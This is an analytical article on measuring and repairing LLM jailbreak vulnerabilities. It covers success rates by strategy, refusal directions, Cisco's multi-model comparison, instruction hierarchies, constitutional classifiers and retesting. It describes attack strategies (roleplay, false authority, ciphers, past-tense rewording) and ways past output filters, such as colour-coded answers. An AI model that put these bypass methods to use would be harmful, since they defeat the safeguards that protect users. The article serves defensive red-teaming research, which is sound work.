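Earlier experiments support both explanations. The model that Klerings and colleagues trained only on imperative requests still answered most conditional ones, a clear case of refusal that depends on the form of the request. But Qwen 2.5 7B could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones inside the unusual template that Zhang and colleagues used, so the harm clearly mattered. Most models probably fall somewhere in between. Knowing the failure mode doesn't show whether a weakness is narrow or general, because competing objectives and mismatched generalization can each affect one strategy or many.

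### The any-strategy rate

An attacker can try more than one strategy, so her prospects depend on the any-strategy rate, the share of base requests answered under at least one of them. If a tester tries each strategy once on every base request, and the success rates are *p*₁ to *p*ₖ, then

max(*p*₁, …, *p*ₖ) ≤ any-strategy rate ≤ *p*₁ + … + *p*ₖ

These are the limits that applied to AI4I's two attacks, extended to any number of strategies. (The rate also can't exceed 100%, even if the sum does.)

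| | Highest single rate | Sum of the rates | Any-strategy rate | If successes were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 38% | 40% | 38–40% | 39% |
| Model B | 11% | 40% | 11–40% | 34% |

The last column is calculated on the assumption that the strategies succeed independently of one another. Model B's value is 1 − (0.91 × 0.89 × 0.90 × 0.90), or about 34%.

Model A's weakness is narrower, but an attacker who tries all four strategies will get answers to at least 38% of the requests. Under the same attack, Model B would answer a larger share only if the four strategies succeeded on almost entirely different requests. The attacker also doesn't need to know about Model A's weakness in advance. If she claims a credential on five randomly chosen requests, she has about a 91% chance of getting at least one answer, and she can then use that strategy for the remaining requests.

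Model A is easier to repair, though. If its developer stopped every authority claim from working and nothing else changed, the any-strategy rate would fall to between 1% and 2%. If Model B's developer did the same for roleplay, the rate would still be between 10% and 29%. Whether a weakness is narrow therefore affects how a developer might repair it, but doesn't indicate how much risk it carries, because the attacker chooses the strategy.

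To calculate the exact any-strategy rate, a tester must keep the result for each request. Two models' rates are comparable only if she used the same strategies and the same number of attempts on both, because adding a strategy can raise the rate but never lower it. Each added strategy also gives the judge another chance to flag a harmless reply by mistake. If the judge wrongly flags 5% of the replies from a model that never gives a harmful answer, and its errors are independent, testing with four strategies would give that model an any-strategy rate of about 19%.

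### Observations that separate the two explanations

If the model answers many direct harmful requests, its refusal training is weak and the developer should fix that first. A rate near zero rules out that problem, but the model may still have a narrow gap, or its refusals may depend on how a request is phrased. Kimi K3.1 Pro answered almost no direct requests, yet a single fixed attack still succeeded against it.

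**Overlap between strategies.** Suppose two strategies each succeed on 10 of 100 base requests. If the successes were independent, about one request would succeed under both strategies. If eight do, the model is probably weak on those requests however the user presents them. The safety data may cover a harm category poorly, or the requests may be too mild to deserve a refusal. An even breakdown across strategies, like Model B's, can therefore result from a narrow weakness, one limited to certain subjects rather than certain strategies.

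If the strategies succeed on only one or two of the same requests, refusal seems to depend on the form of the request. But overlap can also be low because the model chooses its words partly at random. To check for this, the tester should run one strategy twice and count the successes the two runs share. If two runs of the direct request overlap as little as the direct request and roleplay do, the low overlap between strategies is not evidence that refusal depends on form.

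Overlap is less useful for Model A. Authority impersonation succeeds on 38 requests in a hundred, but the other three strategies together succeed on at most two, which is too few to compare.

The tester should reword both the successful and the failed prompts. If several differently worded claims of authority all succeed about 38% of the time, Model A is vulnerable to such claims. If only one wording works, the weakness may be specific to that wording.

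Rewording the failed prompts is a better test of whether the weakness is narrow. If new roleplay prompts succeed 20% of the time where the old ones succeeded 1%, the developer had blocked the old prompts but not roleplay in general. GPT-3.5 had this problem in November 2023, when a few typos made an old template work again. The study by Zhou, Yao and colleagues showed that even the direct requests need rewording.

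If training a model against one strategy also lowers the success rates of others, the strategies probably exploited the same weakness. If only the targeted strategy's success rate falls, they probably exploited separate weaknesses, or the model learned only to recognize the training prompts.

An improvement on the other strategies would be hard to see in Model A, because their rates are already 0% or 1%. The tester would need a reworded or new strategy that works before the repair and is kept out of training. She would also need harmless requests in the same forms, to rule out a general rise in refusals.

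### One refusal mechanism or several

With an open model, researchers can also look for a common cause in the activations. The best-known result is from Arditi and colleagues in 2024. As *Minionese* (2026) recounts, they found that a single direction in a model's activations controlled refusal. Removing that direction made models answer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. If *r* is a vector of length 1 along the direction, removing it means replacing each activation *h* with

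*h* − ⟨*h*, *r*⟩ *r*

so that nothing of *h* remains along *r*. If refusal depended on this direction alone, every successful strategy would have to weaken it somehow, and strengthening it might protect against all of them.

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) later reported a more complicated structure, in which many directions can control refusal and together form a cone. Each direction in the cone is a sum λ₁*b*₁ + … + λₙ*b*ₙ, where the vectors *b* are perpendicular to one another and no weight λ is negative. The researchers found cones with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, which came from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families.

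*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the activation directions for 11 kinds of refusal. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was typically between 0.4 and 0.6, and several pairs were close to perpendicular. Yet adding any of these directions to the activations had much the same effect. It increased refusals of harmful requests but also increased false refusals. The paper attributes this to a core of internal features that all kinds of refusal share, while features specific to each kind shape the style of the refusal.

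A shared core makes a general failure possible, because an attack that suppressed it could defeat every kind of refusal. But a model weak against one strategy may not be weak against the rest, because strategies can interfere with refusal at different stages. A cipher may prevent the model from recognizing the harm. Roleplay may leave that recognition intact but weaken its influence on the reply, as Chowdhury and colleagues found. *Minionese* describes similar evidence from Zhao and colleagues (2025), who found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal and showed that a model can still represent a request as harmful after a jailbreak has suppressed the refusal. Fixing the weakness to ciphers could therefore leave roleplay as effective as before.

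### Whether signs of one attack predict another

In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether different attacks work in the same way. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and sent the resulting prompts to five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They then trained classifiers, known as probes, to predict from a model's activations whether a prompt would succeed. The probes used only activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

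The researchers first tested the probes on new prompts from attacks they had seen in training. Then they took the most successful attacks, left one at a time out of the training data, and tested the probes on the missing attack. The table gives the probes' accuracy, with a range in the last column because the study used three kinds of probe:

| Model | Attacks seen in training | Attack left out of training |
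|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | At least 70% | 47–61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Over 80% | 55–62% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Over 80% | 55–64% |
| Ministral 8B | Over 80% | 74–79% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | At least 70% | 41–51% |

Except on Ministral, the probes were often little better than guessing on new attacks. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks depend on different features of the prompt, which would suggest separate local gaps rather than one general fault. They describe Ministral as a model without explicit safety training. Perhaps safety training creates the differences between attacks by blocking some and missing others, but one model is not enough to establish that.

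A probe could also fail on new attacks because it had only learned to recognize which attack produced each prompt. That could be enough to do well in the first test, since success rates varied widely between attacks. On Llama 3.1 8B, the median attack succeeded 4% of the time and the best one 40%. But it would not help with an attack the probe had never seen, even if all the attacks worked in the same way. Comparing successful and failed prompts within a single attack would avoid this problem.

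The two columns are also hard to compare. The first test used equal numbers of successful and failed prompts, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The second used every prompt from each left-out attack, and these probably weren't evenly split between successes and failures. If an attack succeeds 15% of the time, a probe that always predicts failure is right 85% of the time.

The same study contains some evidence for a shared cause. The researchers used their probes to adjust the models' activations, then sent the models 100 plain harmful requests. Without adjustment, the models complied with 21.0% of the requests on average. The most effective probe reduced this to 4.8% when used for defense and raised it to 41.0% when used for attack. The researchers had trained that probe mainly on jailbreak prompts, yet it changed responses to plain requests. They chose settings that roughly preserved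 scores on a general knowledge test, but such a test wouldn't reveal an increase in false refusals.

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, also found signs of a shared cause. For each type of jailbreak, they compared a model's activations on the same requests with and without the jailbreak, and took the average difference as a vector. The vectors formed groups that matched the type of prompt, such as personas or fictional settings. But steering the model with a vector from one group also helped prevent jailbreaks from other groups. The models included Vicuna 13B and Qwen1.5 14B, which are both now old.

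These results are compatible, because attacks may leave different traces in the activations and still depend on some of the same refusal mechanisms. If so, a monitor based on the traces of known attacks could miss a new one, while a change to the shared mechanisms might help against both known and new attacks. Kirch and colleagues acknowledge that universal features may exist in a form their probes couldn't detect.

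### Jailbreaks that work on many models

A prompt that defeats one model often defeats others too. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, an ICLR 2026 paper, reports tests of 33 jailbreaks on 20 open-weight models. In a talk about the paper, first author Angell (2026) said the researchers applied every jailbreak to 313 harmful requests and drew ten replies to each prompt.

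Researchers tested whether jailbreaks transfer more often between models that represent text in similar ways. To measure similarity, they gave two models the same harmless prompts, found which other prompts had the closest activations to each one in each model, and checked how closely the two models agreed. More similar models tended to share more jailbreaks. The correlation was weak across all 20 models and stronger among those with at least 14 billion parameters. Jailbreaks that worked strongly on the first model were also more likely to work on the second.

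The researchers then made some pairs of models more similar by training one on the other's replies to harmless requests. Jailbreaks transferred more often afterwards. Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals by itself, so they also included examples of refusals in the training data.

If two developers left different gaps in their safety data, training one model on the other's harmless replies shouldn't pass those gaps on. The experiment therefore suggests that some weaknesses come from the way models represent language, and filling individual gaps may not fix them. But the experiment compares models, while a strategy breakdown compares strategies within one model. A prompt that claimed false authority could work on all 20 models even if they all resisted roleplay and ciphers.

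Persona-style jailbreaks transferred far more often than ciphers. The paper interprets this as evidence that attacks in natural language exploit representations that models share, while ciphers depend on quirks of particular models. A simpler possible explanation is that many of the models couldn't read the ciphers. Angell similarly noted in the talk that a model may give a harmless reply to a prompt with all its vowels removed because it doesn't understand the question. A fairer comparison would count, for each cipher, only the models that can decode it.

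Despite the category's name, Angell's examples of persona-style attacks include appeals to authority and claims of an educational purpose, so the result covers more than roleplay.

### Cisco's comparison of 15 models

The largest comparison by strategy across recent commercial models comes from the technology company Cisco. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Each model received 2,006 adversarial prompts that allowed a single reply. The researchers also made 6,986 multi-turn attacks, an average of 466 per model, in which the attacker could adapt to the model's replies. These are the results for six of the models, with Nova 2 Lite's single-turn rate calculated from the published difference:

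| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

The order of the models changes a lot between the columns, and Nova 2 Lite goes from one of the weaker models to the most resistant of the 15. A low success rate in one kind of test is therefore weak evidence of general resistance. The difference between the columns isn't an increase over a no-attack baseline, though, because the single-turn prompts were already attacks, and the researchers had chosen some of them for their high success rates.

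Conley and Chang then divided the multi-turn attacks into five strategy families, which Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* lists as roleplay, contextual ambiguity, reframing after a refusal, splitting the request into pieces, and gradual escalation. Roleplay, the only family that matches one of the four strategies compared here, had the highest average success rate at 29.89%. Gradual escalation had the lowest at 20.04%.

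Vulnerability varied far more between models than between strategies. Within each strategy family, the most and least vulnerable models differed by 79.51 to 89.25 percentage points. Conley and Chang take this as evidence that an overall rate can hide weaknesses to particular strategies, and recommend that developers publish a separate rate for each family.

The recommendation is sensible, but the gaps are poor evidence for it. If each model were equally vulnerable to all five families, Grok without reasoning would have a rate of 88.30% in every family and Nova 2 Lite a rate of 7.89%, a gap of 80.41 points each time. Most of the gaps Cisco found are close to this or a little larger, so they could come almost entirely from models that are strong or weak in general. A narrow weakness would appear as a difference between strategies within one model.

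Grok without reasoning had high rates in all five families, with no sign of a narrow weakness, and Conley and Chang describe its vulnerability as broad. They also report that models with low overall rates, such as Claude Opus 4.5, varied noticeably between families. Some of that variation may be chance. If the attacks were divided evenly, each model faced about 93 per family. For a model with a true rate of 12% in every family, the highest and lowest observed rates could differ by up to 13 points by chance alone, even if every attack were independent.

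The study may contain the data for a better test, because most harm categories received five attacks per model, possibly one from each family. If so, Cisco could count how often different strategies succeeded on the same goal. It could also calculate the exact share of goals on which at least one strategy succeeded. For Claude Opus 4.5, the average success rate of 11.16% over five strategies shows only that this share is between 11% and 56%.

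In the single-turn tests, a procedure called "Soft Paraphrase" succeeded 29.21% of the time, second only to "Imposter AI" at 37.50%. If a mild rewording works that often, refusal may depend heavily on how a request is phrased, but Conley and Chang don't report how often the same requests succeeded before the rewording, so the models may have answered many of them anyway. They also treat the accuracy of the judging as out of scope.

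In Cisco's tests, switching on reasoning roughly halved the success rate of multi-turn attacks on Grok, from 88.30% to 43.47%, and also lowered the single-turn rate. Help Net Security reports this correctly, but Infosecurity Magazine reported that reasoning made Grok much more vulnerable. Switching on reasoning doesn't involve training against any particular strategy, so a broad change can sometimes reduce a broad weakness, though in this case it didn't eliminate it.

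Conley and Chang also recommend reviewing any model whose single-turn and multi-turn rates differ by more than 15 points. Eight of the 15 models meet that condition. The rule helps find uneven models, but it would miss a model that answered 60% of the attacks in both tests, so it needs a separate limit on the rates themselves.

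## Choosing a repair from the breakdown

Grok became harder to attack when it reasoned before answering, but a developer rarely has such a simple remedy and usually has to decide what to change. Hardening means changing a model's training, or the safeguards around it, to lower attack success. A strategy breakdown helps a developer choose a repair because a high rate under each strategy tends to have a different cause:

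| Where the rate is high | Likely cause | First repair to try |
|---|---|---|
| Direct requests | An unclear policy, or too few refusal examples on the subject | Clarify the policy and add refusal data |
| Roleplay | Staying in character outweighs withholding the detail | Train on stories that continue without the detail |
| Authority impersonation | An unverified claim works as permission | Train on which sources carry authority |
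| Encoded payloads | Safety training doesn't extend to the decoded request | Judge the decoded meaning, or check the output |
| Every strategy | Refusal depends on the form of the request | Train on attacks generated across many strategies |

The tester's controls may show that a different repair is needed. Chowdhury and colleagues found that instructions about how to answer raised the rate of harmful replies more than a persona or a scenario did. A developer who sees this pattern should train against those instructions first, because training on examples about fiction would leave much of the problem unfixed.

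### Which gap to repair first

The strategy with the highest success rate isn't always the most urgent, since many of its answers may be useless to an attacker. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group with Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as its founding members, has drafted a rating that takes this into account. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* explains that it grades a jailbreak from zero to three on four properties:

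- **Capability gain:** how much the attacker can do that other tools wouldn't already allow.
- **Capability scope:** how many unrelated kinds of task the jailbreak works on without a redesign.
- **Ease of deployment:** how little effort it takes to use.
- **Ease of discovery:** how little effort it takes to find.

The gain counts most and limits how far the other three grades can move the final rating. Model A's gap would probably get high grades for ease, because anyone can type a false credential. Whether it needs urgent repair would depend on what the model then provides.

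The rating covers only cyberattacks. The Forum is taking comments on the draft until December 21 and advises against relying on the rating during that time. The four properties are still a sensible checklist for other harms.

### Direct requests: the policy and the refusal data

If a model answers many direct harmful requests, the developer should first have two people judge which answers in a sample break the policy. If they often disagree, the policy is unclear, and more training data would only teach the model the same confusion. If they agree, the developer can find the subjects where failures cluster and write refusal examples for those.

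Deliberative alignment, which Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2024, connects the two tasks by teaching the model the policy itself. The developer puts the relevant part of the policy in the prompt and asks a model to use it when reasoning about a request. A judge model, which also has the policy, discards poor replies. The developer then removes the policy from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the remaining examples, so it has to learn to recall the rules unaided. The last stage is reinforcement learning. Changing the policy still requires new training, but a model can generate most of the data.

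Refusal data can also ask for the wrong thing. For the firework question, for example, the best reply may be a partial answer. In OpenAI's safe-completion training, which the company described in 2025, the reward for a reply is a product:

reward = *helpfulness* × *safety*

Both scores run from 0 to 1, and the reward is their product. In an invented example, a full answer might score 1 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, for a reward of 0.2. A curt refusal scores 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. General advice on safe distances, without the dangerous figure, scores 0.6 and 1, which gives it the highest reward of the three, 0.6. A reply with a safety score of zero gets no reward, however helpful it is. Yuan and colleagues reported that this training made models safer on such ambiguous requests and more helpful overall, and that the remaining failures were less severe.

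OpenAI still uses the approach. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives safety scores for the model's replies to biology prompts without the filters used in deployment. The score rose from 0.911 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.970 for GPT-6 Astra on dual-use requests, which have both harmless and harmful applications, and from 0.943 to 0.998 on severe requests. The prompts include red-teaming attempts as well as ordinary traffic, so the scores don't measure direct requests alone.

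### Roleplay: keep the story, leave out the detail

A developer could close a roleplay gap by training the model to refuse stories, but the result would be Model D, which refused even harmless questions inside the fiction. Paired examples avoid this. For the chatbot that must not name the murderer, the training data might include these:

| Prompt | Target reply |
|---|---|
| The retired detective's friend asks who did it | In character, he talks about the rain and the long drive home, and keeps the name to himself |
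| The friend asks which town it happened in | In character, he names the town |
| A reader asks who did it, with no story | The chatbot says that it can't reveal the ending |
| A reader asks which town, with no story | The chatbot names the town |

The first two rows share the same story, so the model can use only the question to predict whether to withhold something. The tone of the first reply also matters, because if every safe reply in the data dropped the character, the model would learn to treat leaving the story as the safe option, even with honest novelists.

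In 2024, Jiang and colleagues followed this plan to build a public dataset for *WildTeaming at Scale*. They searched records of real chatbot conversations for ways users had tried to get around refusals, sorted these tactics into about 5,700 groups, and combined them to disguise requests. The dataset has about 262,000 examples of four kinds: harmful and harmless requests, each in plain and disguised form. Models trained without some of these kinds were worse at balancing refusals of harmful requests with answers to harmless ones.

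The table's rows also work as a scoring guide for reinforcement learning. The judge should give the highest score to a reply that stays in character and withholds the name, a lower score to one that abandons the story, and the lowest to one that reveals the name. For an open model, a developer can also limit how far the model moves from its default character, as Lu and colleagues did with activation capping, but this may also make the model play villains less convincingly.

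### Authority: who may give instructions

False orders and false credentials need different repairs, although both appear under authority impersonation.

The main method for handling false orders is to rank instructions by their source. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed this in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), where they compared language models with an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. An ordinary computer doesn't let a stranger's program rewrite the system's settings. Similarly, their ranking puts the developer's system message above the user's messages, and the user's messages above outside text such as web pages.

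The researchers trained GPT-3.5 on artificial conversations in which instructions from different levels either agreed or conflicted. When the instructions agreed, the target reply followed both. When they conflicted, the target was the reply the model would have given without seeing the lower-ranking instruction. The paper reported that resistance to system prompt extraction improved by 63% and resistance to jailbreaks by more than 30%, although the researchers had left jailbreaks out of the training data.

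A later paper, *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), trains models on a finer hierarchy of five levels. It uses direct preference optimization, which shows the model pairs of replies and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse one. Pairs get more weight when the worse reply breaks a higher-ranking rule. Letting a web page override the platform's safety rules therefore counts as a worse mistake than letting it override a user's formatting preference.

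By 2026 this part of the problem looked nearly solved in OpenAI's own tests, though the results depended on which attacks were used. GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.99% of users' attempts to override system or developer instructions. It also resisted 99.79% of malicious instructions in outside content, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. For 1,810 attacks that the red-teaming company Gray Swan had selected from its public contests, OpenAI reports an estimated 8.5% chance of at least one success in 15 attempts. That chance would be about 3% if each attempt failed independently 99.79% of the time.

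An instruction hierarchy does little about false credentials. A user who says she is a nurse contradicts no instruction from the developer, so there is no conflict to resolve. The repair is to train on the same request with and without the claim, using the same target reply for both whenever the answer is too dangerous to depend on an unverified statement. The data should also include the irrelevant and confirmed credentials from the earlier test. If it contained only false credentials and refusals, the model might learn to distrust anyone who mentions a job. The confirmed examples, in which the system prompt confirms the user's credential, teach the model that confirmation should change the answer.

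Confirming a user's claim requires a check outside the conversation. OpenAI's Daybreak Blue program gives verified security workers broader access to its models. In the company's tests, moving from standard access to Daybreak Blue raised Astra's completion rate from 2.4% to 92% on requests to demonstrate that a software flaw was exploitable, and from 7.4% to 76.9% on requests for simulated attacks on a client's systems. Honest professionals who can get such access don't have to rely on unverified claims, so the developer can make the model stricter about those claims with less disruption to their work.

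### Encoded payloads: the decoded meaning or the output

The first thing to check is the decoding rate. If a model, like Model F, rarely decodes the requests, training on encoded requests will matter mainly for a more capable successor. If the model decodes most of the requests and answers them, it needs to apply its policy to the decoded text.

A reasoning model can do this by restating the request in plain words before it decides. Guan and colleagues found that deliberative alignment improved a model's handling of encoded harmful requests even when its safety data contained no encoded examples. If encoded examples are needed, half of them should be harmless, or the model may refuse requests just because they are encoded, as Llama 3.1 8B did.

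The alternative is to check the model's output. An attacker can disguise a question in many ways, but the answer has to contain the harmful information in a form she can use. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), from Anthropic, describes a pair of filters that apply this idea. The developer writes a constitution, which is a plain-language list of content to block and allow. Language models then generate examples of each kind, and further processing varies their form. The developer trains the two classifiers on these examples, along with a large amount of harmless text to limit false alarms.

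One classifier screens the prompt, and the other screens the reply as the model writes it and can stop it partway through. The two complement each other because an attacker who wants a disguised reply has to ask for it in the prompt, where the first classifier can detect the request. Red-teamers spent an estimated 3,000 hours on an early version without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that gets detailed answers to most of the forbidden questions. An improved version raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

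One weakness of the design was that its output filter judged each reply on its own. If a reader assigns a color to each suspect and tells the detective-novel chatbot to answer with a color, the reply "green" gives the murderer away, but nobody could tell from that word alone. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Perez and Sharma, 2026) replaced this filter with an exchange classifier, which judges the reply together with the conversation that led to it.

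Reading whole conversations takes more compute, so they first screen all traffic with a lightweight classifier and pass on only suspicious exchanges. As an invented example, if the lightweight classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the heavier one uses 100, and 1.5% of exchanges reach the second stage, the average is 1 + 0.015 × 100, or 2.5 units per exchange. This is a fortieth of the compute needed to run the heavier classifier on every exchange.

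The complete system used one-fortieth as much compute as the researchers' first exchange classifier (not the 2025 filters). It refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, no attack got answers to all eight target questions that were as detailed as the unprotected model's.

That standard is demanding for an attacker, and a system can meet it while still leaking answers to some questions. Zhu and colleagues found complex ciphers and an automated search that got past a current classifier on most of their test prompts. The two-stage design also lets some attacks through, because whatever the first stage misses never reaches the second. If the first stage catches 95% of harmful exchanges and the second blocks 95% of those, about 10% get through.

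Ciphers make this worse when the lightweight classifier can't decode them. A probe on the model's own activations may do better, since the model has to decode the request to answer it. Perez and Sharma combined such probes with their external classifiers. OpenAI uses a related method in Astra for higher-risk cases. When the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the service pauses the reply and runs a separate check to determine whether to block it. Each model needs its own probes because activation patterns differ between models.

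### Training against many strategies at once

Fixing weaknesses one strategy at a time suits Model A. Model B fails about equally often under each strategy, at 10%, so it needs examples from many strategies, including some that nobody on the team has thought of.

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan et al., 2024) was an early way to produce them. The program kept a grid with harm categories along one side and attack styles, such as roleplay or misspelling, along the other. At each step, it took a prompt from the grid and had a language model rewrite it for a different harm and style. A judge then compared the target's replies to the new prompt and to the prompt already in that cell, and kept whichever prompt drew the more harmful reply. This filled the grid with varied attacks instead of many versions of the best one. Fine-tuning Llama 2 7B Chat on safe replies to such prompts cut the success rate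 of similar new prompts from over 90% to under 1%. When the researchers repeated the search on the fine-tuned model, they still found successful attacks, though fewer.

OpenAI's current version of this idea is GPT-Red, a model that the company trains to attack its other models. Astra's training included attacks from automated red-teamers, and the static jailbreak test in its system card suggests a large improvement. The test measures the model without its filters. The first two columns of figures show the share of attacks that each model refused, and the last is calculated here from the card's description of the test:

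| Subject | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Astra against the unfamiliar attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% | At least 94.6% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% | At least 96.4% |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 94.7% | At least 89.4% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% | At least 96.6% |
| Cyberattacks | 59.0% | 91.5% | At least 83.0% |

The rates for GPT-5.6 Sol exaggerate the improvement, because OpenAI's attacker models wrote the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models. OpenAI also warns that the prompts don't represent ordinary traffic. Astra's rates are more informative, because half of the prompts in each row came from an attacker that supplied none of Astra's training data. The card combines the two halves, so the last column gives the lowest share of that attacker's prompts that Astra could have refused, assuming it refused every prompt from the other attacker.

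### What the system cards leave out

The table sorts results by subject, so it shows that cyberattacks are Astra's weakest area but not whether the successful prompts used stories, credentials or ciphers. A reader therefore can't tell which of the repairs above is still incomplete. The test of conflicting instructions is the closest to a result for a single strategy, and it covers only false orders.

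The card's other jailbreak test uses attackers that adapt over several turns. Astra succeeds on a request only if none of *n* attempts gets harmful help, and the card plots the success rate against *n*. This is the right way to show the effect of persistence, but the rate again combines results from whatever strategies the attackers chose.

Anthropic similarly groups its summary of safety results for Claude Sonnet 5 under its usage policy, user wellbeing, and bias and integrity. It also reports that it updated its multi-turn tests to keep up with changing attacks, and that Sonnet 5 tends to raise concerns about a request's purpose earlier in a conversation than previous models did.

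Developers have a reason to withhold detail, since attackers could use a table of success rates by strategy to decide where to start. But a breakdown into four or five broad families would reveal little that an attacker couldn't find in an afternoon. It would also let outsiders check whether a new model had become more vulnerable to one strategy while its average improved.

### The Sapienza detection experiment

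A filter can check for harmful content, as the constitutional classifiers do, or for signs of an attack. Giarrusso and colleagues tested the second approach on 91 successful attack dialogues from their red-teaming challenge. They left out the tasks about secret words, system prompts and arbitrary restrictions, where malicious intent was a matter of opinion. They showed GPT-5 only the user's messages and asked it to name the jailbreak technique or label the conversation benign. In a second run, they added their taxonomy of strategies to the instructions.

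| | Detected with the taxonomy | Missed with the taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| **Detected without it** | 58 | 2 |
| **Missed without it** | 13 | 18 |

Detection rose from 65.9% to 78.0%. Both runs used the same dialogues, so the difference depends only on the 15 whose result changed: 13 were newly detected and 2 were newly missed. If the taxonomy had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. The 95% interval for the 12-point gain is roughly 4 to 20 points, again treating dialogues by the same student as independent.

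The test contained no harmless conversations, so it could not measure false alarms. A detector that called everything a jailbreak would have scored 100%. A long list of suspicious techniques may well make GPT-5 more likely to flag conversations in general, particularly those involving fiction or claims of expertise, which appear in the taxonomy but also in many harmless conversations.

Even a small increase in the false-alarm rate would matter in deployment. Suppose 100 of 100,000 conversations are attacks. A repair that raises the detection rate by 12 percentage points and the false-alarm rate by one point would catch 12 more attacks but flag 999 more harmless conversations.

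The researchers had also refined the taxonomy while studying dialogues from the same challenge, which may have made it fit these attacks unusually well. A fairer test would use attacks written by other people, mixed with harmless prompts such as ordinary roleplay, truthful claims about credentials and cipher puzzles.

In a harder test, GPT-5 received the dialogue up to the model's last reply and had to identify which techniques were about to succeed. It found 22% of the correct labels for the seven families without the taxonomy and 26% with it. For the finer categories, the figure rose from 14% to 20%. A developer therefore shouldn't rely on a detector like this to break attacks down by strategy, or to choose a different safeguard for each strategy.

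### Training the model or adding a filter

Either training or a filter can repair most of these gaps. Training allows more varied responses than a filter that only blocks or allows, since the model can stay in character or give the safe part of an answer. Training is also part of the model itself, whereas anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can leave the filter out. This makes training the main defense for those models, although further fine-tuning can remove it too.

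A developer can change a filter more quickly than it can retrain a model, and without risking the model's other abilities. It can also apply different filters to different customers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model in two forms with different safeguards. The form for general use has extra protections that stop it from doing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Training can achieve something similar but takes more effort. OpenAI taught Astra a second, stricter refusal boundary, which the company can switch on for accounts it considers risky.

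Using both refusal training and a filter helps most if they fail on different prompts. Suppose a model answers 10% of attacks and a filter misses 10% of harmful answers. If the failures are unrelated, only 1% of attacks get through. If the filter misses exactly the answers that the model gives, the figure is still 10%, because the filter blocks none of them. This is why OpenAI trains Astra's refusals in biology separately from its classifiers. A developer who generated the data for both from the same list of attacks would probably leave the same gaps in each.

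Results for GPT-5.6 Sol suggest that the outer layers can contribute a lot. Without them, the model refused only 5.8 to 59% of the prompts in OpenAI's static test. But *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards held when FAR.AI tried to get help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, whereas FAR.AI broke the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each. The two tests used different attacks, and OpenAI had chosen its prompts for their difficulty, so the contrast is only suggestive.

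Some tests don't separate the layers. The safety index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) tests proprietary models through their developers' own services but runs open-weight models locally, without safety classifiers. This reflects the options an attacker really has, but a proprietary model could score better entirely because of its filters, even if the model itself is vulnerable to roleplay attacks.

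When a serious gap is found in a deployed model, it is usually practical to block the attack with a filter first and then include it in the next round of training. The training may have to be repeated. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that the two GPT-6.2 models, released two months after Astra, resisted jailbreaks less well than Astra in early tests. OpenAI adjusted their refusal boundaries in response. It also tightened the default restrictions on risky cybersecurity requests because the new models were better at exploiting software flaws. OpenAI acknowledged that they were less useful than Astra for permitted security work.

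## Checking that the repair generalises

When a developer adjusts a model's refusals, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.2, the attacks that prompted the change usually stop working. That is weak evidence of a repair, because the model may have learned only to recognize those prompts, or to refuse anything that resembles them. Suppose the developer of the invented Model A, which answered 38% of requests that came with a claim of authority, has now trained it on false credentials. A retest should try these, in order:

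1. new variants of authority impersonation
2. strategies that the developer held out of training
3. the old attacks
4. adaptive attacks
5. legitimate requests that look like attacks

The tester should send the same prompts to the old and new versions of the model under the same conditions. If the repair fails on new variants, the developer can go back to the training data before paying for adaptive attacks, which cost far more.

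### New variants of the repaired strategy

Changing the tense of a request can get past refusal training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, used a language model to turn 100 harmful requests into questions about the past. GPT-4o, then a leading model, answered 1% of the direct requests, but 57% of the past-tense versions on the first attempt and 88% at least once in 20 attempts. The 57% is the fairer figure to compare with the 1%, since repetition alone can raise a success rate. Future-tense versions were less effective, with 61% answered at least once in 20 attempts.

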